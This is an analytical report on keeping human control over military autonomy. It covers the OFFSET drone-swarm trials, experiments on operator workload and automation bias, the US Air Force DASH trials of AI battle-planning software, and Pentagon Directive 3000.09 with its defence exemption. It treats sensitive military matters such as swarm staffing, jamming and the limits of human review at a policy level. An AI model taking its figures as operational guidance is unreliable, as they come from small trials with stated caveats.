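The longest overload happened on 17 November, when the radio network kept failing. The commander was trying to get the system to accept commands for 30 virtual robots, far fewer than on the day before. Later in the shift, strong winds brought drones down while the headset was not showing current positions, and colleagues were urging the commander to recall the rest.

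One of the commanders felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose robots. It sometimes assigned real drones to a task meant for virtual ones, which could endanger the safety crew standing among the aircraft. The commander had to pick out the right drones one by one, and a mistake could have hurt someone. Without the group command, the commander was controlling robots individually, as the fan-out formula assumes, and could no longer think about the wider mission.

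The same commander described sending out robots when their displayed positions were at least half a minute old, and called it "flying blind". A drone travelling at 10 metres a second covers 300 metres in that time, enough to cross much of a small town. The commander's workload might still look normal, because issuing a play is just as easy when the map is out of date.

Many other people helped the single commander. They changed batteries, watched for safety, ran the computers that relayed commands, and carried a device through the launch area to revive drones that had been neutralised. A colleague told the commander which parts of the plan to start and often which building to search. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by another OFFSET team, lists five roles behind its swarm, including a "swarm health engineer" who watched the network and the condition of individual robots.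 In that team, the swarm commander left control of the robots to a separate operator. "One person" therefore refers to who issued the commands, and a force would need many more people to keep a swarm running.

When two commanders shared the swarm on the last day, one felt that the job had become easier because he could trust his colleague with the other half of the town. The other found it harder because there was more talking in the room and more doubt about whose command had caused what.

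Both commanders were experts on their own system, and the study had nobody else to compare them with. An ordinary soldier with a few weeks' training might struggle to recognise that the network, rather than a bad command, was keeping the drones on the ground. Training could make up some of the difference, as it did for RAND's crews in the 1950s, but OFFSET did not test how much would be needed. Adams calls the results a first step, "not a final solution".

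The tags also removed the task that the Vincennes and Patriot crews got wrong, which was identifying a track, because a correctly read tag identified whatever an OFFSET robot had found. Adams and colleagues warn that real sensors would produce more false identifications and could increase the commander's workload. Live video might help a person check, but in earlier exercises the pictures were poor, there was little bandwidth to send them, and robots inside buildings had no connection.

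### Noticing one missing drone

The OFFSET study measured how hard the commanders were working but not how many problems they missed, and a person can miss a great deal without feeling busy. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues directly tested how well people notice problems in an experiment published in April 2026, *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*.

Thirty-four people in Britain and the United States watched seven-second clips of simulated drones, each red, blue, green or yellow, flying across a map. One drone vanished between two and four seconds into each clip. At the end, the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental workload from 1 to 7. A viewer who missed it and guessed would be right about a quarter of the time.

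The researchers tested whether the number of drones people had just been watching made a difference. In the first study, 16 people watched clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the swarm size stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24, and the size could change by up to 16.

Small changes in swarm size made little difference to accuracy but affected how hard the task felt. When the swarm shrank by two drones, people tended to find the task as hard as before, or harder than when they had watched the smaller number all along. Hunt and colleagues suggest that the effort of the previous clip lingers. When the swarm grew by two, people tended to find the task no harder, or even easier, than did those who had started with the larger swarm.

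With jumps of eight or more, these differences in reported workload faded and a difference in accuracy appeared. People were less accurate after a sudden increase than in clips where the number had stayed the same, and more accurate after a sudden decrease. Several said the sudden increases made them feel stressed or panicked. This suggests that operators are less reliable at noticing faults just after a swarm suddenly doubles, and that their reported workload may not reveal the problem.

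The experiment differs greatly from a real operation. The participants were members of the public, the clips were very short, and everyone knew that exactly one drone would disappear, so the test is weak evidence of how well people stay alert for an hour when nothing goes wrong. Hunt and colleagues point out that software can usually report that a drone has dropped out, and they think operators will spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems than watching for missing drones.

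The OFFSET trials suggest that counting drones can be a problem even when software tracks them. During the longest overload of the visitors' day, which lasted more than three and a half minutes, the commander was trying to work out how many robots were still active, how many had been neutralised and how many needed new batteries. The display showed each robot's status, but the commander had to decide from that what the swarm could do next. Swarms in combat will also change size suddenly. Soon after the first launch that day, a large part of the swarm was neutralised.

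The two studies are compatible, because a commander can send out a hundred robots without much effort and still be unable to tell which of them has just gone wrong. Hunt and colleagues also doubt that researchers can define a single swarm size that people can manage, since the number depends on the task, the display and the swarm's behaviour.

### Small swarms in practice

Swarms used in combat have so far been much smaller than OFFSET's. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal described a Ukrainian unit that used software from a local company, Swarmer, usually with three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs. Soldiers chose the target area and decided whether to attack, while the drones coordinated which would strike and when. The unit said it needed three people for this instead of nine.

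The software tripled the number of drones each soldier could operate, but only from a third of a drone to one. These figures come from people who use or sell the system, not from an independent test, though a unit under fire has good reason to drop software that does not help.

An American live-fire test also used three drones. One operator could manage four in the corrected fan-out example, so a success with three provides little evidence of the most an operator can handle. A live-fire test is more useful for finding out whether drones can coordinate an attack with real explosives, which OFFSET could not show because its robots used tags and radio signals instead.

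The Pentagon wants to go much further, and in January 2026 it announced a prize competition worth up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would let a commander direct many different vehicles by describing the desired result in ordinary language. The announcement describes what the government hopes to buy and is not evidence that any product can do this yet. China's Atlas is also designed to let a small crew command many drones, but the claims about it come from the Chinese side, which has an interest in impressing foreign armies as well as its own.

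Ordinary language would be quicker to learn than OFFSET's menus, but it could lead to unintended attacks like the launch that followed the Patriot director's order in 2003. A play has a fixed meaning that a crew can practise. If software has to interpret a new sentence each time, the operator needs to check its interpretation before the drones act, which takes up some of the time saved.

A drone that loses its radio link can return home, wait or carry on with its last order. If the operator is in the loop and has not yet authorised an attack, the drone must not attack, so an enemy can stop it by jamming the link. If the operator is on the loop, jamming removes the operator's ability to stop an attack, and a drone that carries on is then out of anyone's control. OFFSET's robots had to keep working without contact because they lost it whenever they entered a building. This was acceptable in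 the trials because the most serious error they could make involving a civilian was to misread a printed tag.

Jamming also affects many drones at once, and the fan-out formula leaves out simultaneous emergencies of this kind. The operator can't solve the problem with a play, because the play would have to travel over the jammed link.

### Commanding a swarm and checking its targets

Suppose an operator sends a hundred drones to search a town, using ten plays an hour that each take two minutes to prepare. Commanding the swarm takes 20 minutes of every hour. If each drone also reports three possible targets an hour and the operator needs 20 seconds to check each one, checking the 300 reports takes 100 minutes for every hour of searching.

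One person who did nothing else could check 180 of them. To keep its checkers busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, the force would need three people for checking and another to command the swarm. With 200 drones, commanding might still take 20 minutes an hour if the plays stayed the same, but checking would take 200 minutes.

The reports would not arrive evenly either. If ten came in together, a single checker would reach the last one after three minutes, and by then a reported vehicle could have driven away or a child could have walked up to it. Better software could remove many false reports before anyone saw them. But the operator would then rely on the software's judgement for every target it discarded and, unless its errors were easy to spot, for most of those it kept.

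An operator can avoid the queue by approving a group of attacks in one command, for example by telling twenty drones to destroy any armoured vehicle they find in a given area. Aegis crews do something similar when they decide in advance which kinds of track the ship may engage. The operator is still in the loop in the sense that nothing fires until a person gives an order, but that person has approved a description of a target without looking at anything the drones will hit. This may be reasonable in an empty desert where only the enemy has armoured vehicles, but much less so in a town where both sides drive the same kind.

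The OFFSET trials produced evidence about issuing plays but almost none about checking targets. An army that wants a person to look at each target has to base its staffing on the number of targets it expects to find, even if it needs few people to direct the drones.

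## People approving machine recommendations: the US Air Force's DASH trials

Software can now write plans faster than people can read them, so a planning staff can face the same backlog as someone checking a swarm's targets. In 2025 the U.S. Air Force began a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) with battle managers, who watch a battle on consoles and direct aircraft and other weapons. Software suggested what to do, and the battle managers made the choice. The Air Force's figures show that the software was very fast, but they give less information about how much faster the whole team became and very little about how carefully people checked the suggestions.

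### What the battle managers had to decide

The Air Force divides the command of a battle into 52 kinds of decision, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and each early DASH round dealt with one of them. In April 2025, American and Canadian battle managers in Las Vegas had to work out which actions, such as attack, rescue or resupply, were possible, permitted and desirable when they found something on the battlefield. Four companies and a team of military programmers wrote software to help them, according to Henley's (2025) report for the Air Force's public affairs staff, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

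The July 2025 round was about choosing weapons for targets. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that a single attack might need a data link, weapons on two aircraft and a third aircraft to gather intelligence, and that finding them all was slow. The software read each order and produced a ranked list of weapons, often with an explanation.

In September 2025 British operators joined the Americans and Canadians, and the task expanded to cover whole plans. One problem was to reroute aircraft whose home base had been damaged, and another was to protect a drifting Navy vessel.

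The Air Force then combined the three tasks in MASH, a "Multi-" version of DASH run in May 2026. Each company's software used the output of the one before it, and Space Force members worked alongside the Air Force crews. Another DASH round followed, which a photograph caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* dates to July 2026.

The first round measured the new software's benefit by having battle managers work through one scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the software. This order favoured the software, because the crews had already had some practice when they used it. RAND's crews in the 1950s had multiplied their capacity through practice alone. A fairer test would start half the crews with the software and half without it.

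### How fast the software was

| Round | Task | People alone | With the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Which actions to consider | No times published | Teams decided seven times faster; the software gave three times as many valid answers |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon to use | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Complete plans | About 19 minutes; 48% valid | Under a minute; 97% valid for the best tool |
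| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in about that time, according to one captain |
| DASH, July 2026 | Actions and plans for ambiguous problems | No figures published | No figures published |

The claims about speed vary even within one round. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the trials, gave the DASH 2 times in the table, which make the software 120 times faster at producing a set of options. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) divided the times by the number of options and got 400 times faster. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. A battle manager recalled that a task without help took about 10 minutes, not 16. These sources may have been measuring different things.

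The most useful figures count people's time as well as the software's. In DASH 1, teams using the software took a seventh of the time, on average, to make a decision. Captain Adam Sochia's MASH figure, reported in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, suggests a gain of five or six times. The software produced options more than a hundred times faster than people, but teams finished their work only five to seven times faster. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between rounds, but a gap like this would appear if people took up most of the remaining time. Sochia's crew would have spent about 10 minutes on each task with the software's help, and if the software needed one of those minutes, people used the other nine.

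Sochia compared his crew with its own performance a week earlier, so practice may explain part of the gain. Ohlund told reporters that analysis of the data was still under way, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

### Fast plans that would not have worked

Claude said that some of the options in DASH 2 were not "completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example of software that proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. Such a plan looks reasonable to anyone who does not check the weapon against the weather report. Claude blamed the programmers' two-week deadline, which left no time to build in all the checks.

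One company's suggestions in that round were valid about 70 per cent of the time, and correcting a single algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. The Air Force considered the software about as accurate as people.

In DASH 3, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were valid, against 48 per cent of the plans that people made, Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. This compares the best of several tools with typical human performance, and the tool had other advantages, which Ohlund described in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The company behind it had converted all the briefing material into a form its software could read. The people had about 20 pages to absorb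 and an hour to solve problems outside their normal training, and they were deliberately rushed. One of them was a fairly junior airman with no experience in electronic warfare.

These conditions explain the low human score, but it is still relevant because people in a real war may also be tired, junior and faced with an unfamiliar problem. The 97 per cent score is harder to apply to real operations because the organisers added weather by hand, as events such as a closed airfield, so it is weak evidence that the tool would have avoided the mistake with the infrared weapon. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing such a plan is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

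Combining several tools can compound their errors. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time, and any error spoils the plan, 73 per cent of the plans will work (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If each is right 97 per cent of the time, 91 per cent will work. The Air Force has not published a validity rate for MASH that would show whether this happened.

The software also tends to help people most with the subjects they know least about. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that DASH made him think of satellites and ships when he would normally have thought of aircraft. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' equipment. Someone in his position may be unable to tell whether the software's suggestion would work.

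### The time it takes to check

Suppose a staff needs 15 minutes to make a plan unaided. Software produces ten options in 10 seconds, and a person needs a minute to check each one. The total is 10 minutes and 10 seconds, which is only about 1.5 times as fast.

total time = software's time + (number of options × time to check one)

Software that produced the options in one second would save the staff only nine seconds, whereas halving the time for each check would save five minutes. Checking 15 options takes longer than planning by hand. In DASH 2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At a minute each, a person would need five hours to check the options for one problem, so in practice people see only the options that the software ranks highest.

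The same example shows that the staff can save time by checking less. The figure for checking until one option passes is based on the assumption that 70 per cent of the options are valid.

| What the staff does | Time | Gain over planning unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Checks all ten options | 10 min 10 s | 1.5 times |
| Checks the top three | 3 min 10 s | 4.7 times |
| Checks until one passes | About 1 min 36 s on average | 9 times |
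| Approves the top option unchecked | 10 s | 90 times |

The approach in the last row restores nearly all the speed but removes the safeguard. If the software ranks valid and faulty options equally highly, three approved plans in ten will not work. Stopping at the first option that passes is a reasonable compromise when any workable plan will do. It is less suitable for an attack near civilians, where the second option might also work and cause less harm.

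A minute may also be too short to check a plan properly. To reject the infrared weapon, the checker has to know what kind of sensor it carries and look up the cloud cover over the target. With a dozen such details in every plan, a thorough check could take nearly as long as making the plan.

### Whether people check

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people respond to a machine's advice on a simpler military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The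 advice was right half the time.

People who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the machine and that more knowledge corrects this. The pattern is consistent with their conclusion, but switching was not always an error, because half the advice was right. People's confidence in their own ability also affected how often they switched. Those who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, against more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

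In May 2025, 236 U.S. Army cadets at West Point took the same test. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds, in which a careful person could work out the right answer, and the survey group did so in 9.0 per cent.

These percentages understate the problem because they also count rounds in which the AI was right. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. The cadets thus rarely showed the blind trust in a computer that critics attributed to Patriot crews in 2003.

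The cadets' training may explain the difference, but they were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, little better than guessing. A difference remained after the statistical model allowed for this. However, the public had taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were volunteers who had not yet served as officers, and nobody could die if they were wrong. The experiment did not test the other main form of automation bias, in which people miss a danger when the machine gives no warning.

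### Too little trust

The data do not support a further claim by Kahn and colleagues, that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make under-trust far more common than over-trust. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and on average four rounds in nine came with AI advice, so there were about 520 easier rounds with advice. The paper's total is 516, so it appears to include all of these, even those in which the cadet had already given the right answer. The 229 "rejections" would be nearly nine-tenths of the rounds in which the AI was right, and in most of them the cadet and the AI probably agreed. The same counting makes the rates for wrong advice too low, since some cadets had already made the same mistake as the AI.

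Real examples of under-trust are not much clearer. The crew of USS Vincennes misread or overlooked data from the ship's Aegis system. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew rejected the computer's correct identification of an airliner, but Aegis made no such identification for the crew to reject. The War Zone gives a better example, a pilot in a DARPA test who switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

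How much harm over-trust or under-trust does depends on how good the alternative is. If the DASH 3 results held in a real operation, a commander who accepted every plan from the best tool would approve 3 faulty plans in 100, while one who rejected them all and used the staff's own plans would approve 52. Under-trust would then be much worse than over-trust. In DASH 2, where people and software made errors at about the same rate, accepting every suggestion would have been no less accurate than planning by hand, and rejecting them all would mainly have wasted time.

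Better software can also make people worse at checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors when a machine was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. More accurate software can still be the better choice, because fewer faulty plans may get through overall. If 70 per cent of plans are valid and the checker catches four-fifths of the faulty ones, 6 faulty plans in 100 get through, compared with 3 if 97 per cent are valid and the checker catches none. The danger is that the commander relies on a human check that no longer catches faulty plans.

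### Designing the approval step

Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the machine's answer for themselves, and that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can make misplaced trust more likely. This is a reason to be cautious about the DASH 2 tools that explained their rankings. DefenseScoop reports that the explanations gave battle managers more confidence, but that is an improvement only if they are more confident when the software is right than when it is wrong.

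People could also give their own answer before seeing the machine's, as they did in the aircraft experiments. This works for a quick identification, but for a plan that takes 15 minutes it would use up all the time the software saves. Staff might instead list the few things any plan must get right, such as fuel and weather, before looking at the options.

A display of the software's confidence could direct attention to its weakest suggestions, but the experiments give mixed evidence that people would use it. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while comparable members of the public hardly responded to this. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as good judgement. It was sensible, but the label was useless in the experiment because well-tested advisers were wrong as often as the others. A badly calibrated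 display could mislead a real crew in the same way. A confidence score also would not have exposed the infrared weapon, because software that ignores cloud would not report lower confidence under an overcast sky. A list of what the software did and did not consider would be more helpful in that case.

According to the calculation, showing fewer options saves the most time for the least effort. If each option had an independent 30 per cent chance of being faulty, all three options on a short list would be faulty less than 3 per cent of the time. But options from the same software can share a fault. If the software does not account for the weather, all three may depend on a clear sky. A short list should therefore contain plans that differ in ways that matter, such as the kind of sensor they use.

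A commander can also approve a whole category of plans in advance and leave people to check the rest. Suppose 20 problems arrive in an hour, each with three options that take a minute each to check, so that checking fills the hour. If 12 of the problems are routine, such as refuelling flights over friendly territory, and the commander has approved them as a class, checking the rest takes 24 minutes. However, a plan that the software wrongly treats as routine gets no check, so the categories should depend on facts that are easy to confirm, such as whether the plan involves firing a weapon.

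Inserted test cases are faulty plans that supervisors add to see whether the checker catches them. If 3 real plans in 100 are faulty, and 5 of every 100 plans on the screen are planted, the checker meets about 8 faults in 100 and has more reason to stay alert. In the Army's experiments at Fort Bliss, however, extra signals tended to make trainees worse at detecting the real ones. The organisation can also use the tests to measure whether its safeguard works, but it needs many of them. A checker who catches 8 out of 10 planted faults could have a true success rate anywhere from under half to nearly all. Supervisors must also remove every planted plan before anyone can carry it out.

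A second reviewer helps if the two people make different mistakes. The Air Force already has a form of second review for attacks in space or on computer networks, because a battle manager cannot order them and must prepare the options for a general. But each may rely on the other to check the plan. The report of a dive reached the Vincennes's captain unchecked in much this way. Reviewers should therefore judge the plan separately and bring different knowledge to it. A specialist in electronic warfare would have been more useful to the junior airman in DASH 3 than a second airman with the same training.

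Software can check for some faults without a person. Once a battle manager has noticed that the software ignores cloud, for example, a programmer can add a rule that rejects infrared weapons in bad weather. People would then have fewer faults to find, but they would be looking for ones nobody had thought of yet.

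## Rules that keep a person in charge: US Directive 3000.09 and its exception for defence

A commander who approves routine plans as a class decides in advance that a person need not check each one. The Pentagon has done something similar for weapons in Directive 3000.09, its main rule on them. The directive dates from November 2012, and a revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. It is internal policy that binds the armed forces, but the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

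Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Weapons that an operator can still stop, such as a Patriot battery in automatic mode, also count. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but selecting a type of tank is not enough. Drones that a commander orders to destroy any armoured vehicle they find in an area are therefore autonomous weapons.

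### What the directive requires

The current directive's best-known sentence requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), used the same phrase, and neither version defines the appropriate level. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear this up, and the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, also noted the omission.

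The directive is deliberately vague about the level of human judgment it requires. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks, the American government argued that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that computers do some tasks better than people. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, and it bans no weapon outright. Michael Horowitz, who co-authored the aircraft-identification experiments, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision. He told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision was "not a major policy change".

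The other requirements are more specific. The services must test a weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, something RAND's simulated bombers of the 1950s could not do, and test it again after its software changes. If the weapon can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get the operator's input. The display must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. The services must also certify that operators have been trained in what the weapon can do and periodically review that training, but the directive doesn't set a number of hours or a pass mark.

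An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the whole process.

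### The revision ordered in 2026

The directive's text may change. On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year afterwards. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to American policy.

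US policy may be heading toward systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, a move from in the loop to on the loop. The Pentagon's unpublished doctrine on choosing targets, revised in April 2026, anticipates such systems, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, which is a stronger promise than anything in the directive.

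Some critics want a wider definition of weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The 2023 directive does not cover systems that are not weapons. This probably excludes planning tools like those in the DASH trials, although a bad plan from one could send aircraft to the wrong target.

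Congress is also considering rules. A senator introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 8 June. By July, a Senate panel had approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Neither step changes the law by itself.

### The exception for defence

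Some autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. The main exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that engage equipment ("materiel") in "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". They must protect a site with people at it or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board. In 2012 the exemption covered only fixed sites and platforms that carried their own defences. The 2023 version also allows a weapon elsewhere on a network to defend them.

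The exemption makes the operator's limited speed a legal ground for lighter scrutiny of the weapon. It covers time-critical attacks, which leave the operator too few seconds to decide, and saturation attacks, which require too many decisions at once.

But the directive does not set a number of seconds or targets. In the earlier time-budget calculation, a ship's crew had 11 seconds to decide about a fast missile and 61 about a slower one. Eleven seconds is surely time-critical, but 61 is debatable. The answer also depends on the crew, because 20 seconds is too short for an operator who needs 25 but enough for one who needs 15. A service that trained its operators badly could therefore claim that more of its weapons qualify for the exception.

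The table applies the conditions to a Phalanx gun, a Patriot battery and a swarm that searches a town and attacks what it finds.

| Condition | Phalanx on a crewed ship | Patriot in automatic mode | Swarm searching a town |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage | Doubtful, with 2 to 5 seconds to act | Sometimes; hard against ballistic missiles | Only while the radio link works |
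| It engages equipment | Yes | Yes, though some of that equipment has a crew | Only if its orders exclude people |
| The defence is local | Yes | Yes for an air base; unclear for a city | No |
| The attack is time-critical or a saturation attack | Yes | Yes for ballistic missiles; often not for aircraft | No |
| It protects people | Yes | Yes | Not its purpose |
| **Senior review** | Not needed | Not needed for missile defence | Needed, unless an operator selects the targets |

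The Phalanx fits the exception for defence best, but its operator can supervise it only to a limited extent. It fires 50 rounds a second, so an operator who took two seconds to notice a mistake and press a button would stop it after 100 rounds.

The Army fielded Patriot long before the directive existed, so the conditions matter mainly for new versions. Semi-automatic mode would not exempt it, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons applies only to those with no autonomous mode. To be exempt, Patriot therefore has to qualify as a defensive system. The word "materiel" does little to protect pilots, since the Pentagon's dictionary has long counted aircraft as materiel. More importantly, the exemption depends on how planners intend to use a weapon, not on what it hits. In 2003 the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind of urgent threat the exemption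 is meant to cover.

A different swarm, made up of interceptor drones protecting an air base from attacking drones, would meet every condition if an operator supervised it. If the drones protected a deployed uncrewed ship, they would qualify under a separate exemption, added in 2023, which covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and does not require the attack to be time-critical. The lack of that requirement is odd, because a force can wait longer when it is only risking a machine.

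### The case for lighter review

The deaths on the Stark show that waiting can be fatal. The crew can also describe the target in advance with some confidence, because very little other than a missile skims the sea towards a ship at hundreds of metres a second. A missile has nobody on board, so shooting one down by mistake harms no one. An automatic response is more humane when the choice is between certain deaths from delay and a small chance of a wasted burst of fire.

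Local defence limits the damage from a mistake. A gun with a range of one mile covers about 3 square miles. A missile battery with a range of 40 miles would cover about 5,000, with many more friendly and civilian aircraft in that area. The gun's crew can know what is nearby, and the danger ends when they switch the gun off or the ship leaves.

An exempt weapon still needs testing, trained operators and a legal review, and officials must record why it qualifies. Commanders may not use it in other ways without the approval that the exemption waived. Abolishing the exemption would only make three senior officials examine the design. It would not put a person back in the loop, because the directive allows on-the-loop weapons anyway.

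That examination takes time, and the Pentagon increasingly treats delay as a danger. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of waiting for counter-drone weapons alongside the risk of using them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless something important has changed. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth reissued the memo in November. The reissued memo leaves the rules on using the weapons unchanged and does not count a purchase as a success until operators have the training and permission to use what was bought.

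This is a convincing case for exempting the Phalanx but a weaker one for exempting Patriot, because the exemption applies regardless of what other aircraft are nearby. A senior review might have asked how well the computer would perform in airspace as crowded as Iraq's in 2003.

### Bode and Watts: control as a formality

The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts think the problem is broader than one exemption. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), they argue that decades of automation in air defence have left operators with a minimal role, and that governments have come to treat this as normal without ever deciding it was acceptable.

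They used public sources to catalogue 28 air-defence systems from around the world, and recorded which parts of finding, tracking, selecting and attacking a target each system could do by itself. They then studied failures in detail: the Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns, and the destruction of a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014 and a Ukrainian one near Tehran in 2020.

In their view, meaningful control requires operators to understand how the system chooses targets, know enough about the situation, and have the time and ability to question the machine. Automation makes the system harder to understand, takes people out of the work that would keep them informed, and leaves them only a few seconds to object. Someone still presses the button or watches the screen, so the force can claim to have human control. Hawley similarly criticised "positive human control" when a crew only authorises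 what the computer recommends.

The point about habit is the most original part of the argument. If a government judges what is "appropriate" by looking at weapons already in service, each system makes the next one easier to accept. The American exemption fits this well. Its conditions closely match what Phalanx and Aegis were already doing in the 1980s, and the 2023 revision extended the exemption to networks and uncrewed vehicles.

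The evidence for the loss of control is weaker. A catalogue built from public sources can show what a machine can do, but not how often crews let it. Patriot, for example, had an automatic mode in 1984, but the guidance was not to use it, and the captain of the Stark normally kept the Phalanx off automatic. The catalogue's twenty-eight systems give a broad view of the technology, but they don't measure whether operators exercise less judgement today than in 1960.

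The failures are also a biased sample, since Bode and Watts chose them because something went wrong. Studying them is a sensible way to learn how control breaks down, but it can't show how often that happens. Automation was also not the main cause in every case. The crews of the Vincennes and of the launcher near Tehran had plenty of control and used it badly. The Vincennes's computer showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was diving. Near Tehran, according to Iran's aviation authority, the crew failed to realign its launcher after moving it and fired without the required clearance.

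Bode and Watts have a good answer to this last objection. A crew that can fire but does not understand what it is seeing lacks control in the sense that matters. They and the directive's supporters mainly disagree over when control has to happen. Supporters count the judgement that goes into designing a weapon, setting its limits and switching it on. Bode and Watts want judgement about the particular target as well. A Phalanx crew can have good control over its gun by the first standard but almost none by the second, and training would not change that, because nobody can assess a missile in two seconds.

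### Meaningful human control and the talks in Geneva

The standard that Bode and Watts had in mind comes from the campaign for a treaty. The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and it soon became common in the United Nations talks. States have never agreed on a definition, but the phrase implies a minimum level of control that every weapon must meet. The American standard of "appropriate" judgement allows for no human judgement over an individual shot if the situation calls for it.

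The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that autonomous weapons are defined by what they do. This kind of definition doesn't distinguish attack from defence, so it includes a Phalanx on automatic. A government could argue that a gun aimed at missiles is not a "lethal" weapon, but this is harder to argue for a Patriot that can hit a crewed aircraft.

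The International Committee of the Red Cross would restrict defensive weapons. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, its 2021 position proposes limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of their use, and on the situations in which forces may use them, such as only where no civilians are present. It also wants a person to supervise these weapons and be able to step in. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots has a similar plan, with a ban on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control.

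A Phalanx on a warship in the open sea would probably meet the Red Cross's limits, provided the crew turned it on only when they expected an attack. A Patriot battery in automatic mode might not, if airliners share the airspace. So the proposals differ from the American exemption most in how they treat civilian traffic. The Red Cross would restrict the weapon when civilians are present, whereas the American conditions concern the attack and the people being attacked.

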